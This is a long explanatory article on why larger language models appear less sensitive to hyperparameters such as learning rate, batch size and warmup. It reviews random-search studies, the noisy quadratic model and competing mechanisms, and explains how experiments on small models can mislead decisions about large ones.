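# Why larger language models are less sensitive to their hyperparameters, and how small experiments can mislead

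## Learning rate, warmup, the output head and what sensitivity means

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token in a text from the tokens before it. A token is a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. The network makes its predictions with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters, which training sets through repeated updates. Before training, developers choose hyperparameters, such as how far each update may move the weights, how much text to process between updates, and how to begin and end the run. A configuration is one complete set of hyperparameters, and each training run tests one configuration.

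A bad configuration raises the error of the finished model, and in several studies it raised the error of small models far more than that of large ones. This matters because developers use small models, which are cheaper to train, to decide how to build large ones. If a small model does badly only because its settings were poor, an experiment on it can lead developers to the wrong choice for the large model.

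### Loss, and the settings that control training

A training program feeds the model a batch of text, and at every position the model assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The program compares these probabilities with the actual next token to compute the loss, the number that training is meant to reduce. For each weight, it then computes the gradient, which is how the loss would change if that weight moved slightly, and moves the weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. It repeats these steps with a new batch.

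The loss at one position, measured in nats, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right token, and researchers average it over many positions. A model that spreads its probability evenly over a vocabulary of 50,432 tokens has a loss of ln 50,432, or 10.8 nats per token, which is roughly where training starts. In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) trained a model with 901 million parameters to a loss of 2.943 nats per token. At that loss, the geometric mean of the probabilities given to the right tokens is about 5% (e to the power −2.943).

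Losses in nats per token are hard to compare across tokenizers, the programs that cut text into tokens, because a model with longer tokens has more text to predict each time. Some researchers therefore report bits per character, which they get by dividing the loss by ln 2 (0.693) to turn nats into bits, then by the average number of characters in a token. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, cut 96 gigabytes of web text into 22.9 billion tokens, or about 4.2 characters each. At that length, 2.943 nats per token is about 1.0 bit per character, and a gap of 0.1 bits per character is about 0.29 nats per token.

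The conversion matters when comparing what studies count as "near the best". *Small-Scale Experiments*, a 2026 study from Meta and New York University by Lourie, Cho and colleagues, uses 0.1 bits per character as one of its thresholds. In plots of their own search, Porian and colleagues faded out every configuration that was worse than the best by 0.03 nats or more, a threshold about ten times as strict.

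Loss is a fairly good stand-in for ability when models are trained on the same mix of data, but not when the training data differ. Lourie and colleagues rely on a 2025 result that models trained on the same mix perform about equally on other tasks when their losses are equal, whatever their size or architecture. When they compared two architectures themselves, accuracy on several multiple-choice tests followed the same curve against loss for both.

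The learning rate is the number that scales each update. If it is too low, the model barely improves during the run. If it is too high, the updates overshoot and the loss may climb without recovering, which researchers call divergence. Most developers vary the rate during training. It rises from near zero to its peak during warmup, the opening phase, because full-sized updates to random initial weights can destabilize training. Learning-rate decay later lowers it. For years developers usually used the cosine schedule, which lowers the rate along a smooth curve from the peak. According to *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026), this schedule was too rigid for growing projects because developers had to fix the total number of updates in advance. Large projects have moved to warmup-stable-decay schedules, which hold the rate constant after warmup, often for weeks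 or months, and lower it only in a final phase.

Batch size is the amount of text used to compute each update. For a fixed total amount of text, a larger batch gives a less noisy gradient but allows fewer updates.

The network represents each position in the text as a vector, a list of numbers whose length is the model's width. The output head, or unembedding, is the last linear layer, which turns that vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary. It has one weight for each pair of vector entry and token, so the number of weights is the width times the vocabulary size.

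### One small run from start to finish

The smallest model that Porian and colleagues trained has three layers, a width of 96 and 5.17 million weights, not counting the input embedding (the lookup table that turns tokens into vectors). The output head accounts for 96 × 50,432 = 4.84 million of them, which leaves 0.33 million for everything between the embedding and the head.

They tuned their models on runs of 20 tokens per weight, or about 103 million tokens for this model. They chose a batch size of 20 sequences of 2,048 tokens, so each update processes 40,960 tokens and the run has about 2,500 updates. With 256 sequences per batch, the value the same team used before tuning, the same text would give fewer than 200 updates.

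They set the warmup's length in tokens equal to the number of weights in the model. Here that is 5.17 million tokens, or 126 updates, during which the learning rate climbs from near zero to its peak of 0.013. It stays there for the remaining 2,400 updates, although the same team found that cosine decay gives a lower loss. The whole run takes about 3 × 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations, and the 901-million-parameter model took about 25,000 times as many.

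The values 0.013 and 20 came from a sweep, a set of training runs that differ in their hyperparameters. Porian and colleagues trained models of 5 to 108 million parameters over a grid of learning rates and batch sizes. They also had to vary β₂, which controls how far back the optimizer (the rule that turns gradients into updates) averages gradient sizes. Small batches give noisy gradients, so the average has to cover more steps. They then fitted formulas for the best learning rate and batch size as functions of model size, and used them to choose the settings for every model. The sweep took 2.04 × 10²⁰ operations, about two and a half times as many as training the 901-million-parameter model once.

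Researchers can choose configurations from a grid or by random search, which draws them at random from a fixed range for each hyperparameter. Either way, they judge a run by its excess loss, the difference between its loss and the best loss attainable at that model size and amount of data. Very small differences aren't meaningful, because two runs with identical settings but different random seeds end at slightly different losses. From repeated runs, Porian and colleagues estimated that spread at about 0.002 nats for losses below 3 and 0.05 nats for losses above 7.

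### Why developers experiment on small models

Small experiments can inform large ones because loss falls in a regular way with scale. A scaling law is a fitted formula for that regularity. Kaplan and colleagues popularised the idea for language models by showing smooth trends across many orders of magnitude of compute, and the form now in widest use, which Lourie and colleagues also fit, is

L(p, d) = ε + a/pᵐ + b/dⁿ

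where p is the number of parameters, d the number of training tokens, and a, b, m and n constants to fit. The term ε is the irreducible loss, which would remain with unlimited parameters and data. The other two terms make up the reducible loss, one part due to the model being too small and the other to its having seen too little text. The formula describes well-tuned models only. A poor configuration adds excess loss on top.

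Training a model with p parameters on d tokens takes roughly 6 × p × d operations, because each weight takes part in about two operations per token when the model makes its prediction and about four more when the gradients are computed. With a fixed amount of compute, developers must therefore trade a larger model against more text, and the split that gives the lowest loss is called compute-optimal. The first two influential scaling laws disagreed about where that split lies. The later one, from 2022, put it at about 20 tokens per parameter at every size, and most researchers now accept that model size and the amount of text should grow together.

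If training text grows in proportion to parameters, compute grows with the square of model size. Lourie and colleagues calculate that one run of a model with 1 billion parameters takes as much compute as 64 runs at 134 million, 1,024 runs at 34 million, or 65,536 runs at 4 million. A 4-million-parameter model trains in under an hour on a single graphics processor. A sweep of 256 configurations at that size takes 1/256 of the compute of the single large run, while the same sweep at 134 million takes as much as four large runs. These comparisons are in arithmetic operations and assume a constant number of tokens per parameter, so a project that trains its small models for longer gets fewer runs from the same compute.

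Experiments are a large expense. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Epoch AI), estimated how much of each company's research spending on compute went to the final training runs of its released models. The share was 9.6% of about $5 billion for OpenAI in 2024. For two Chinese developers that disclosed their accounts when they went public, it was 22.6% of $141 million (MiniMax) and 12.3% of $216 million (Z.ai). The rest paid for experiments at various scales, synthetic data, tests of ideas, and unreleased models.

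The sample is only three companies, and the error bars are wide. For example, about 40% of MiniMax's estimated training cost comes from one video model that could have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. The figures also measure money, and experiments leave processors idle more often than a final run does, so experiments probably account for a smaller share of the operations performed than of the spending. Denain and Wu do not separate hyperparameter sweeps from other research. Still, given these estimates, a method that moves experiments from large models to small ones would clearly be very valuable.

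### Four things that researchers call sensitivity

In the simplest sense, sensitivity is how quickly excess loss grows as a hyperparameter moves away from its best value. In *Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities*, Wortsman, Liu and colleagues (2023) score sensitivity to the learning rate by training the same model at many learning rates, subtracting the best final loss from each of the others, and averaging the differences. They assign a diverged run the loss of a uniform guess.

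Because of that last rule, the score depends heavily on which learning rates a sweep includes. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a uniform guess has a loss of 10.4 nats. If the best run reaches 2.65, a single run capped at 10.4 adds 1.1 to the average of a seven-rate sweep, more than any plausible slope near the optimum would add. Adding one learning rate at which training fails therefore makes the same model look more sensitive.

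A different measure is the share of random configurations that land near the best. Lourie and colleagues use it as their main measure of tuning difficulty, and by this measure larger models are easier to tune. It shows how many random runs it takes to find a good configuration, and it covers all the hyperparameters at once. It too depends on the researcher's choices, here the threshold for "near" and the search ranges. Their ranges are broad, with learning rates from 0.00001 to 0.1, batches from 64 to 4,096 sequences, and warmups from 0.1% to 12.5% of the run. Someone who already knew roughly where to look would search narrower ranges and find a higher share of good configurations in the same model.

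In a third sense, sensitivity is about how many settings matter. Lourie and colleagues treat the loss near the best configuration as a bowl over the space of hyperparameters. The bowl is almost flat in most directions, and γ, the effective number of hyperparameters, counts the independent directions in which it curves. A direction can mix several settings. For example, raising the learning rate and the batch size together might not change the loss, even though raising either one alone would.

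The larger γ is, the faster good configurations become rare as the standard tightens. Configurations with excess loss below x fill a region around the optimum. The region's radius grows with the square root of x, so its volume in γ dimensions grows as x to the power γ/2. If x halves, 71% of the previously acceptable configurations still qualify when γ is 1, and 25% when γ is 4. Lourie and colleagues estimate γ by fitting a curve of this shape, allowing for random noise, to the lowest losses from a random search.

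The number of directions that affect the loss doesn't determine how steep they are, so measures of sensitivity can disagree. Suppose one model depends on a single setting, with the best value in the middle of the search range, and an error of half the distance to the edge raises the loss by 1 nat. Another model depends on four settings, each with one-sixteenth of the curvature, so the same error in any one of them raises the loss by 0.06 nats. The one-setting model is far more sensitive in the plainest sense of the word. But about 5% of random configurations come within 0.01 nats of its best loss, compared with about 0.05% for the four-setting model.

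Finally, some researchers use "sensitivity" to mean how close the best learning rate is to the rate at which training diverges. On a bowl with curvature λ, plain gradient descent with learning rate η multiplies the distance to the bottom by 1 − ηλ at each update. If η exceeds 2/λ, this factor is below −1, so the weights overshoot the bottom by more each time. According to *A Defense of the Quadratic Model* (2026), Cohen and colleagues showed in 2021 that when every update uses the full dataset, training typically settles at this limit, called the "edge of stability", where a slightly higher rate would cause divergence on the bowl that approximates the loss near the current weights. Small-batch training has a similar limit, and shrinking the batch can be enough to cross it. Successful training ordinarily sits at this local edge, so being there does not mean that a run is about to fail. Studies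 of whole runs use a cruder measure, the highest learning rate at which training stays stable.

*LayerRoPE* (Srivastava and Kanan, 2026) reports both that rate and Wortsman and colleagues' score for models of three sizes. The figures below are for its baseline, a Transformer (the standard language-model architecture) that normalises the input of each block.

| Parameters | Best learning rate | Highest stable rate | Sensitivity score (nats) |
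| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 58 million | 0.016 | 0.016 | 0.458 |
| 368 million | 0.004 | 0.008 | 1.069 |
| 1.3 billion | 0.0005 | 0.0005 | 1.162 |

Between 58 and 368 million parameters, the room above the best learning rate widened from nothing to a factor of two, which suggests that the larger model is more forgiving. But its sensitivity score more than doubled, which suggests the opposite. Neighbouring rates in this part of the sweep differ by a factor of two, so the room grew by only one grid step, which could be due to where the grid points happened to fall.

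The rising scores also go against the trend that Lourie and colleagues found, but the two results are hard to compare. Srivastava and Kanan varied only the learning rate, while Lourie and colleagues varied seven hyperparameters at once. Srivastava and Kanan also used different learning-rate grids across their three model sizes, with a maximum of 0.1 for the 368-million-parameter model and 0.008 for the 1.3-billion-parameter one. The larger models trained on fewer tokens per parameter, from 80 at 58 million parameters to about 21 at 368 million and 10 at 1.3 billion, and warmup fell from 10% of the run to 1% at the largest size. Any of these differences could change the score even if model size had no effect.

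## What random searches found at seven model sizes

Unlike Srivastava and Kanan, Lourie and colleagues kept the search ranges and the tokens per parameter fixed as their models grew from 4 million to 268 million parameters. At each size they trained models with randomly drawn configurations and compared the spread of the final losses. The results are the most direct evidence so far that larger models are easier to tune, though several design choices favour that result.

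### How the search worked

Lourie and colleagues measure size in effective parameters. This count includes the output head, leaves out the input embedding (a lookup that needs almost no arithmetic), and adds a term for the computation used by attention, the operation that combines information from different positions in the text. The smallest model has two layers and a width of 64, and the largest has 16 layers and a width of 1,024. All of them follow the design of Meta's Llama models and process 1,024 tokens at a time.

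The models trained on FineWeb-Edu, a public collection of web pages selected for educational value, using AdamW, the usual optimizer for language models. Each model trained on 32 tokens per parameter, more than the 20 that most researchers treat as compute-optimal. Lourie and colleagues saved a checkpoint after every eighth of training, then continued each checkpoint for 25% more updates while lowering the learning rate to nearly zero. Each configuration therefore gave 16 losses, one before and one after this decay for each of the eight checkpoints.

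They drew seven settings at random for each run, from the same ranges at every model size:

| Setting | What it controls | Range |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Peak learning rate | Size of each update | 0.00001 to 0.1 |
| Batch size | Text per update | 64 to 4,096 sequences, in powers of two |
| Warmup | Length of the opening rise in learning rate | 0.1% to 12.5% of the run |
| β₁ | How far back the optimizer averages gradients | 0.7 to 0.999 |
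| β₂ | How far back it averages gradient sizes | 0.9 to 0.9999 |
| Weight decay | How strongly each update shrinks the weights | 0.0001 to 1 |
| RoPE base | How the model encodes the positions of tokens | 1,024 to 1,048,576 |

For most settings they drew evenly on a logarithmic scale, so a quarter of the runs had a learning rate between 0.00001 and 0.0001, another quarter between 0.0001 and 0.001, and so on. For β₁ and β₂ they used a scale that stretches the region near 1, because moving from 0.99 to 0.999 makes the optimizer average over about ten times as many steps.

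The search took 3,814 runs. Compute per run grows with the square of model size, so the 867 runs at 4 million parameters together took about a fifth as much compute as one run at 268 million. The 64 runs at the largest size took more than half of the total compute.

In a second search of 766 runs, at sizes up to 134 million parameters, they also drew the number of layers (2 to 48) and attention heads at random. This was a check on the main search, in which they chose the width and depth at each size by hand.

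### Good configurations became more common

At 4 million parameters, the final losses were spread broadly, and few runs came near the best one. At 268 million, they clustered just above the best loss, and the peak of the distribution was about three times as high. The share of configurations within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss rose from 7.9% at 4 million parameters to 28.1% at 134 million. This share also rose in the search with random architectures, so the trend does not depend on the hand-picked widths and depths.

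Chance can't explain a difference this large. With only 128 runs at 134 million parameters, the 95% margin of error on the 28.1% is about eight percentage points either way, but even the bottom of that interval is more than twice the share at 4 million.

To separate the effects of parameters and text, Lourie and colleagues measured the gap between the best run and the run at the 25th percentile. When this gap is small, a quarter of random configurations are close to the best. Giving a small model more text lowered its loss but barely narrowed the gap, and adding parameters in short runs did the same. The gap shrank sharply only when they trained a large model on more text or added parameters in long runs.

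### The noisy quadratic model

A higher share of good configurations could mean that fewer settings matter, or that the same settings matter less. To find out which, Lourie and colleagues fitted a model of the loss near its best value. Lourie, He and Cho had introduced this model a year earlier in *Hyperparameter Loss Surfaces Are Simple Near their Optima* (2025).

The model starts from the best configuration in the search space, whose average loss is α. If the loss sloped in any direction there, a small step downhill would improve it, so the slope must be zero. Close to that point, the excess loss is therefore approximately a sum of squares:

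loss − α ≈ ½ (λ₁z₁² + λ₂z₂² + …)

Each z is the distance from the best configuration along one direction in hyperparameter space, and each λ is the curvature in that direction. The effective number of hyperparameters, γ, is the number of directions in which λ is not zero. This equals the rank of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss.

Each curved direction multiplies the volume of the region where the loss is below y by a factor proportional to (y − α)^(1/2), so with γ curved directions the volume grows as (y − α)^(γ/2). A random search samples a small enough region about evenly, so the probability of a loss below y grows in the same way.

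To turn this into a probability, Lourie, He and Cho define β as the loss at which the formula reaches 1:

P(loss ≤ y) = ((y − α)/(β − α))^(γ/2)

The formula describes only the best runs, so β is not the worst loss in the search. The distance β − α measures how rare good configurations are among those searched. It is smaller when the loss bowl is shallower or when the search covers a narrower range around the best configuration.

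The value of γ sets the shape of the distribution. When γ is 2, every loss between α and β is equally likely. When γ is 1, losses cluster near α. When γ is above 2, losses become rarer towards α.

The last part of the model is the noise from random seeds, a normally distributed error with standard deviation σ. The four numbers to estimate are therefore α, β, γ and σ. Researchers choose a threshold, fit the curve to the runs below it, and use only the number of runs above it. Lourie, He and Cho advise trying several thresholds and keeping the loosest one that gives a good fit by eye.

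They tested the statistical model on 1,024 random runs in each of three settings: a 33-million-parameter Llama model trained from scratch, the language model DeBERTaV3 fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and the image classifier ResNet18. In all three, the fitted curve stayed inside the 95% confidence bands around the observed distribution. It described the best 44% of runs for the Llama model, 57% for DeBERTaV3 and 34% for ResNet18, so the quadratic region covers a large part of a broad search.

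They also checked the noise by picking eight ResNet18 configurations, from good to very bad, and retraining each 128 times. The error rates followed a normal distribution for all but the worst configuration. Their standard deviation was constant, at about 0.12 percentage points, except in roughly the worst third of configurations. This supports the simple noise term, but only for an image classifier.

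### Fewer directions, or a shallower bowl

In the 2026 search, Lourie and colleagues fitted the noisy quadratic at every model size and every amount of text. The estimate of γ fell from about 2 at the small sizes to 1 at the large ones, and the amount of text affected it much less.

The formula relates this estimate to the share of good configurations. If we ignore seed noise and assume that β − α is 1.27 bits per character at every size, the share within 0.1 bits of the best is 0.1/1.27, or 7.9%, when γ is 2. When γ is 1, it is the square root of that, or 28.1%. Lourie and colleagues observed these shares at 4 million and 134 million parameters. Losing one direction, which lowers γ from 2 to 1, would therefore be enough to account for the whole rise in the share.

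But a shallower bowl would also explain this. If γ stayed at 2 and β − α shrank to 0.36 bits, the share of runs within 0.1 bits of the best loss would also be 28.1%. The two explanations predict different shares only closer to the optimum. Of 128 runs, 18 (14%) would be within 0.025 bits of the best loss if γ had fallen to 1, compared with 9 (7%) if the bowl had become shallower. A careful fit can detect a difference of this size, but seed noise and the choice of threshold both make it less clear.

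More text probably helps by making the bowl shallower. It raised the share of good configurations in large models while γ stayed about the same, and the only other way to raise the share in the formula is to bring β closer to α.

The fall in γ also seems to conflict with an earlier result. In 2025, Lourie and colleagues found that γ stayed the same across architectures that shared a search space. It was 2 for three image classifiers (AlexNet, ResNet18 and ConvNeXt Tiny) and 1 for two versions of DeBERTa. They concluded that γ depends mostly on which hyperparameters are searched. A year later they found that γ changed with model size within a single search space, and they called the combination counter-intuitive. The two results may be compatible, because the earlier comparison covered a much narrower range of sizes. ConvNeXt Tiny has about 2.4 times as many parameters as ResNet18, while the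 largest language model has 64 times as many as the smallest.

### How well the search measured γ

The evidence that γ falls is weaker than the evidence that good configurations become more common. Lourie and colleagues fitted γ to a different share of the runs at each size. The table gives the shares for the full-length runs and the number of runs in each.

| Parameters | Runs | Share used to fit γ | Runs in the fit |
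| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 million | 867 | 8% | 69 |
| 8 million | 826 | 8% | 66 |
| 17 million | 867 | 8% | 69 |
| 34 million | 934 | 12% | 112 |
| 67 million | 128 | 35% | 45 |
| 134 million | 128 | 50% | 64 |
| 268 million | 64 | 50% | 32 |

Widening the window makes sense if the quadratic region covers more of the search space in larger models, but it could also produce some of the fall in γ. At the larger sizes, the density of losses peaks close to the best loss and declines above it. A window that covers half of the runs includes much of this decline, and the formula gives a γ below 2 when the density declines as the loss rises. At the small sizes, the narrow window ends long before the density declines.

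Using the same share of runs at every size would remove this worry, but there are too few large runs to do that. At the earliest checkpoint, after an eighth of training, Lourie and colleagues used the best 12% of runs at 268 million parameters, which left about eight runs to fit a curve with four unknown numbers.

The size of the quadratic region also seems to depend heavily on the search. For the 33-million-parameter Llama model in 2025, the curve described 44% of the runs. For a model of almost the same size in 2026, the researchers used 12% of the runs. The later search also covered batch size and the RoPE base, and it used different ranges for several other settings.

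The fits also kept γ at 1 or above. An estimate of 1 at a large size therefore means one direction or fewer, and it would stay at 1 even if tuning kept getting easier beyond that point.

All the runs used the same random seeds, and the models read the text in an order fixed in advance. This makes configurations of a given size easier to compare, but it means that the estimate of seed noise comes from the shape of the fitted curve and not from repeated runs.

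### Fixed ranges suit the larger models better

The search ranges were the same at every model size, but the same range of batch sizes gave small models far fewer updates than large ones. The 4-million-parameter model trained on about 134 million tokens. At the smallest batch, 64 sequences of 1,024 tokens, that gives 2,048 updates. At the largest, 4,096 sequences, it gives 32, which is hardly any training. The 268-million-parameter model trained on 64 times as much text, so its runs had between 2,048 and 131,072 updates, and its shortest run had as many updates as the small model's longest.

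Other measurements suggest that the best batch size for the smallest models is below the range covered by this search. Porian and colleagues chose 40,960 tokens per update for a model of 5 million parameters, while the minimum in this search was 65,536. *Predictable Scale* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) fits a formula that predicts the best batch size from the amount of training text. It gives about 25,000 tokens, or 25 sequences, for the 4-million-parameter model, which was trained on 134 million tokens. For the 268-million-parameter model it gives about 270 sequences, which is well inside the range. The formula was fitted to runs on 2 billion tokens or more, so the estimate for the 4-million-parameter model is a long extrapolation, but like Porian and colleagues' choice, it is below the range.

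If the best batch for small models does lie below 64 sequences, it would affect both main results. Most random configurations would give a small model far too few updates, which would lower the share near the best loss. The estimate of γ would also be too high. When the best value of a setting lies outside the range, the loss is still sloping down at the edge instead of levelling out inside. The excess loss then grows in proportion to the distance from the edge, not to its square, so the setting contributes a full power of (y − α) to the volume instead of half a power, and adds two to γ instead of one. As models grow and the best batch moves into the range, γ would fall by one even if the number of settings that matter had not changed.

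The measured shares are still useful to someone who searches the same broad ranges at every size, as many researchers would. They are weaker evidence of how sensitive a small model is near its own best settings. A search that fixed the range of update counts instead of batch sizes would separate that sensitivity from the effect of the chosen ranges.

### What the 0.1-bit threshold measures

The 0.1-bit threshold stays fixed while the best loss falls as models grow. Suppose a poor configuration always adds 20% to the reducible loss. As the reducible loss shrinks, the penalty in bits shrinks with it, and the configuration eventually comes within 0.1 bits of the best. Larger models would then look easier to tune even though the percentage penalty had not changed.

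Lourie and colleagues fitted a formula to runs of models with 4 to 34 million parameters, then used it to predict the losses of near-best runs on larger models. The formula assumes that each configuration raises the reducible loss by a percentage, and that this percentage follows the same bowl-shaped function of the hyperparameters at every model size. At 268 million parameters, its typical error was 0.100 bits per character. Letting the bowl's steepness change with model size increased the error slightly, to 0.104, while letting the best configuration change with size reduced it to 0.081.

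So a bowl whose relative steepness stays the same fits the results about as well as one whose relative steepness changes with model size. This is weak evidence, because the ranking of the formulas depended on details of the fitting, and none of them let the number of directions change with size. But there is little sign here that a poor setting hurts a larger model less, as a percentage of its reducible loss.

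The plots that compare the distributions across sizes also leave out the worst 15% of runs, to exclude those that diverged. This makes the shape near the best loss easier to see, but the plots can't show whether larger models diverge more or less often. Divergence may be the main fear for a developer who can afford only one large run.

### How far the result extends

The largest model had 268 million parameters, and many models in use have thousands of times as many. The share within 0.1 bits is known only up to 134 million. The search also covered only one optimizer and one collection of text, and it used the standard parametrization, in which every layer has the same learning rate. Lourie and colleagues point out that the effect of size on γ might change under the maximal update parametrization (μP), which scales each layer's initial weights and learning rate with the model's width so that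 the best base learning rate stays roughly constant. The results also depended on architecture, since the share of good configurations rose only slightly with size when they placed the normalization layers after each block instead of before it.

In *Time Transfer*, Filatov, Ebert and colleagues (2024) had already measured sensitivity under μP on larger models. They trained models at a grid of learning rates and batch sizes and plotted how much the loss rose as the learning rate moved away from its best value. Their two base models had 32 million and 354 million parameters and used the standard parametrization. They then used μP to make wider and narrower versions, with up to 5 billion parameters.

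More training text made the models less sensitive. Each fourfold increase in text cut the penalty for a wrong learning rate by up to half. The effect was stronger in the 354-million-parameter model, and strongest at batch sizes of about 1 to 4 million tokens. By 34 billion tokens of training text, the two base models were about equally sensitive.

Model width, by contrast, made no significant difference under μP. After 34 billion tokens, the curve of loss against learning rate had the same shape for every model from 32 million to 5 billion parameters. If sensitivity fell with size under every parametrization, as one might expect from the random search, the curve would have been flatter for larger models. The result also counts against the idea that the penalty for missing the best learning rate shrinks simply because the loss does. Making a model four times as wide lowered its loss by roughly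 0.6 nats per token, but Filatov and colleagues found the same penalty.

The studies are hard to compare directly. Filatov and colleagues varied only the learning rate and batch size, so they could not determine how many directions in hyperparameter space matter. They also trained their small models for far longer. At 34 billion tokens, their 32-million-parameter model had trained on over 1,000 tokens per parameter, compared with at most 40, including the decay phase, in Lourie and colleagues' search. This may be why Filatov and colleagues found that more training text alone made a small model less sensitive, while Lourie and colleagues saw little change. The measurements are also noisy, because changing only the random seed in Filatov and colleagues' runs could move the best learning rate by a factor of two.

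Li and colleagues trained 3,700 models, the largest set of runs that could settle the question. These included dense models (which use all their weights for every token) of 60 million to 1 billion parameters. For each combination of model size and amount of text, they trained models on a grid of learning rates and batch sizes and drew a contour map of the loss. They found a single valley with a flat region around the best configuration, which agrees with the quadratic model at sizes several times larger than Lourie and colleagues tested. Li and colleagues did not measure how the flat region changes with model size.

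Their results do show that a reasonable mistake raises the loss very little at 1 billion parameters. They took four formulas that other groups had published for choosing the learning rate, most of which also give a batch size, and compared the resulting losses with the best loss on their grid for a model trained on 100 billion tokens. The formulas disagreed with one another, but each came within 1% of the best loss. At a loss of about 2 nats per token, that is a difference of at most 0.02 nats, compared with about 0.29 nats for Lourie and colleagues' 0.1-bit threshold. They did not make the same comparison on a model of a few million parameters, so the result cannot show that such mistakes raise the loss more in small models. The grid is also much narrower than Lourie and colleagues' search. Its learning rates span a factor of 11 instead of 10,000, so it leaves out most of the poor configurations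 that a random search would draw.

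## Why a poor setting costs a larger model less

No study has settled why a poor configuration hurts a larger model less. At least four mechanisms could contribute. Larger models have less reducible loss for a bad setting to increase, and they usually train for more updates. Networks behave more alike as they become very wide, and a long run partly corrects for a badly chosen learning rate. Several mechanisms could operate at once, and some results support more than one.

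### Less reducible loss

If a poor configuration adds a fixed percentage to the reducible loss, the penalty in nats shrinks as models grow. Lourie and colleagues wrote this idea as a formula that joins the scaling law to the loss bowl:

L = ε + (a/pᵐ + b/dⁿ) × (1 + Q)

The first bracket is the reducible loss of a well-tuned model, and Q is a quadratic function of the hyperparameters that is zero at the best configuration. The formula is based on the idea that any sensible configuration should reach the irreducible loss ε if the model and its training text grow without limit.

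Suppose ε is 2 nats per token, and the best attainable loss is 4.4 nats for a small model and 2.8 nats for a large one. A configuration with Q = 0.15 raises each model's loss by 15% of the gap between its best loss and ε. That is 15% of 2.4, or 0.36 nats, for the small model and 15% of 0.8, or 0.12 nats, for the large one. Only the large model would then be within 0.1 bits per character (about 0.29 nats per token) of its best loss.

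Because Q is quadratic, small errors in a hyperparameter raise the loss only slightly at any model size. *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026) checks this with sweeps of eight learning rates. Estimates from only three of the eight rates were off by 3.7% to 8.1% on average for the best learning rate, but by only 0.03% to 0.14% for the best loss. These results support the bowl shape but don't show whether the bowl gets shallower as models grow.

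A rough calculation suggests that shrinking reducible loss could produce most of the trend in the random search. Under the formula, the spread of losses (β − α) shrinks in proportion to the reducible loss, so if γ is 2 at every size, the share of configurations within 0.1 bits of the best loss rises by the same factor. For that share to rise from 7.9% at 4 million parameters to 28.1% at 134 million, the reducible loss would have to fall 3.6-fold. The 2022 scaling law that gave about 20 tokens per parameter has exponents of 0.34 for parameters and 0.28 for text. Parameters and text both grow 32-fold between the two sizes, so the reducible loss would fall by a factor of 2.6 to 3.2, and the share would rise to 21–26%. That is within the margin of error of the observed 28.1%, although the exponents come from other models and other text.

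Lourie and colleagues' test of the formula also favours this mechanism, since letting the bowl's steepness change with model size did not improve the predictions for larger models. But at 268 million parameters, the fixed bowl removed only half of the squared error of a prediction that ignored the hyperparameters. Its typical error was 0.100 bits per character, compared with 0.141 for that prediction.

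The fixed bowl is also hard to reconcile with a falling γ. The distribution of losses was flat at 4 million parameters and peaked close to the best loss at 268 million. If each configuration had added the same percentage to the best loss at both sizes, the distribution would have become narrower and taller but kept its shape, and therefore its γ.

This conflict has a few possible explanations. As the bowl shrinks in absolute terms, the effect of a weak direction can become smaller than the noise from random seeds, and a fit would stop counting it. The best configuration could also change with model size, which the lowest-error version of the formula allowed. For example, if the best batch size moved inside the search range, that alone would lower γ. Or γ might really fall, and the test might have missed it. The test let one direction flatten with size, which is close to letting γ fall, but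 the fit used no model above 34 million parameters, so it could not detect a fall that starts above that size.

The most direct check would be to measure excess loss as a percentage of reducible loss at many model sizes, varying each model's hyperparameters around its own best configuration. If the percentage fell steadily with size, the shrinking reducible loss could not fully explain why larger models are less sensitive.

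### More updates

Larger models usually train on more text and so get more updates, as the table shows for Lourie and colleagues' search. The counts are calculated from their design and leave out the final decay phase. The last column gives the expected share of random configurations with at least 1,024 updates, an arbitrary cutoff.

| Parameters | Updates at the largest batch | Updates at the smallest batch | Runs with at least 1,024 updates |
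| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 million | 32 | 2,048 | 29% |
| 8 million | 64 | 4,096 | 43% |
| 17 million | 128 | 8,192 | 57% |
| 34 million | 256 | 16,384 | 71% |
| 67 million | 512 | 32,768 | 86% |
| 134 million | 1,024 | 65,536 | 100% |
| 268 million | 2,048 | 131,072 | 100% |

The number of updates limits how far the weights can move. AdamW changes each weight by at most roughly the learning rate per update. At a learning rate of 0.00001, the bottom of the search range, 32 updates can move a weight by about 0.0003. If weights start with a typical size of 1/√width, as in Filatov and colleagues' models, this is 0.3% of the starting size in the smallest model, which has a width of 64. The largest model, with a width of 1,024, gets at least 2,048 updates, which can move a weight by up to 0.02, or two-thirds of its starting size. So a learning rate that leaves the small model almost untrained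 can still train the large one.

If this is the main source of the trend, the trend depends on the length of the run rather than the size of the model. A small model trained with smaller batches or on more text should then tolerate poor settings about as well as a large one, and a larger model trained for the same number of updates as a small one should tolerate them no better.

Filatov and colleagues' results fit this well. Extra width lowered the loss without changing sensitivity. Training their 354-million-parameter model on 64 times as much text, at the same batch size of about a million tokens, lowered the loss by a similar amount, about 0.6 nats. But it also raised the number of updates from 2,048 to 131,072, and sensitivity fell over the part of that range where they measured it.

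Porian and colleagues proposed a similar explanation for why they saw more sensitivity to the learning rate than Wortsman and colleagues had, particularly in small models. They trained every model in their sweep of 642 runs on 20 tokens per parameter, whereas Wortsman and colleagues trained all their models on the same amount of text. Porian and colleagues conjectured, but did not test, that this was enough text for the small models to converge fully over a wide range of learning rates.

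Lourie and colleagues' search gives mixed evidence. Training on more text barely narrowed the gap between good and middling runs of a small model and hardly changed γ at any model size, even though the number of updates rose eightfold between the first and last checkpoints. If updates were the only cause, both the gap and γ should have changed more.

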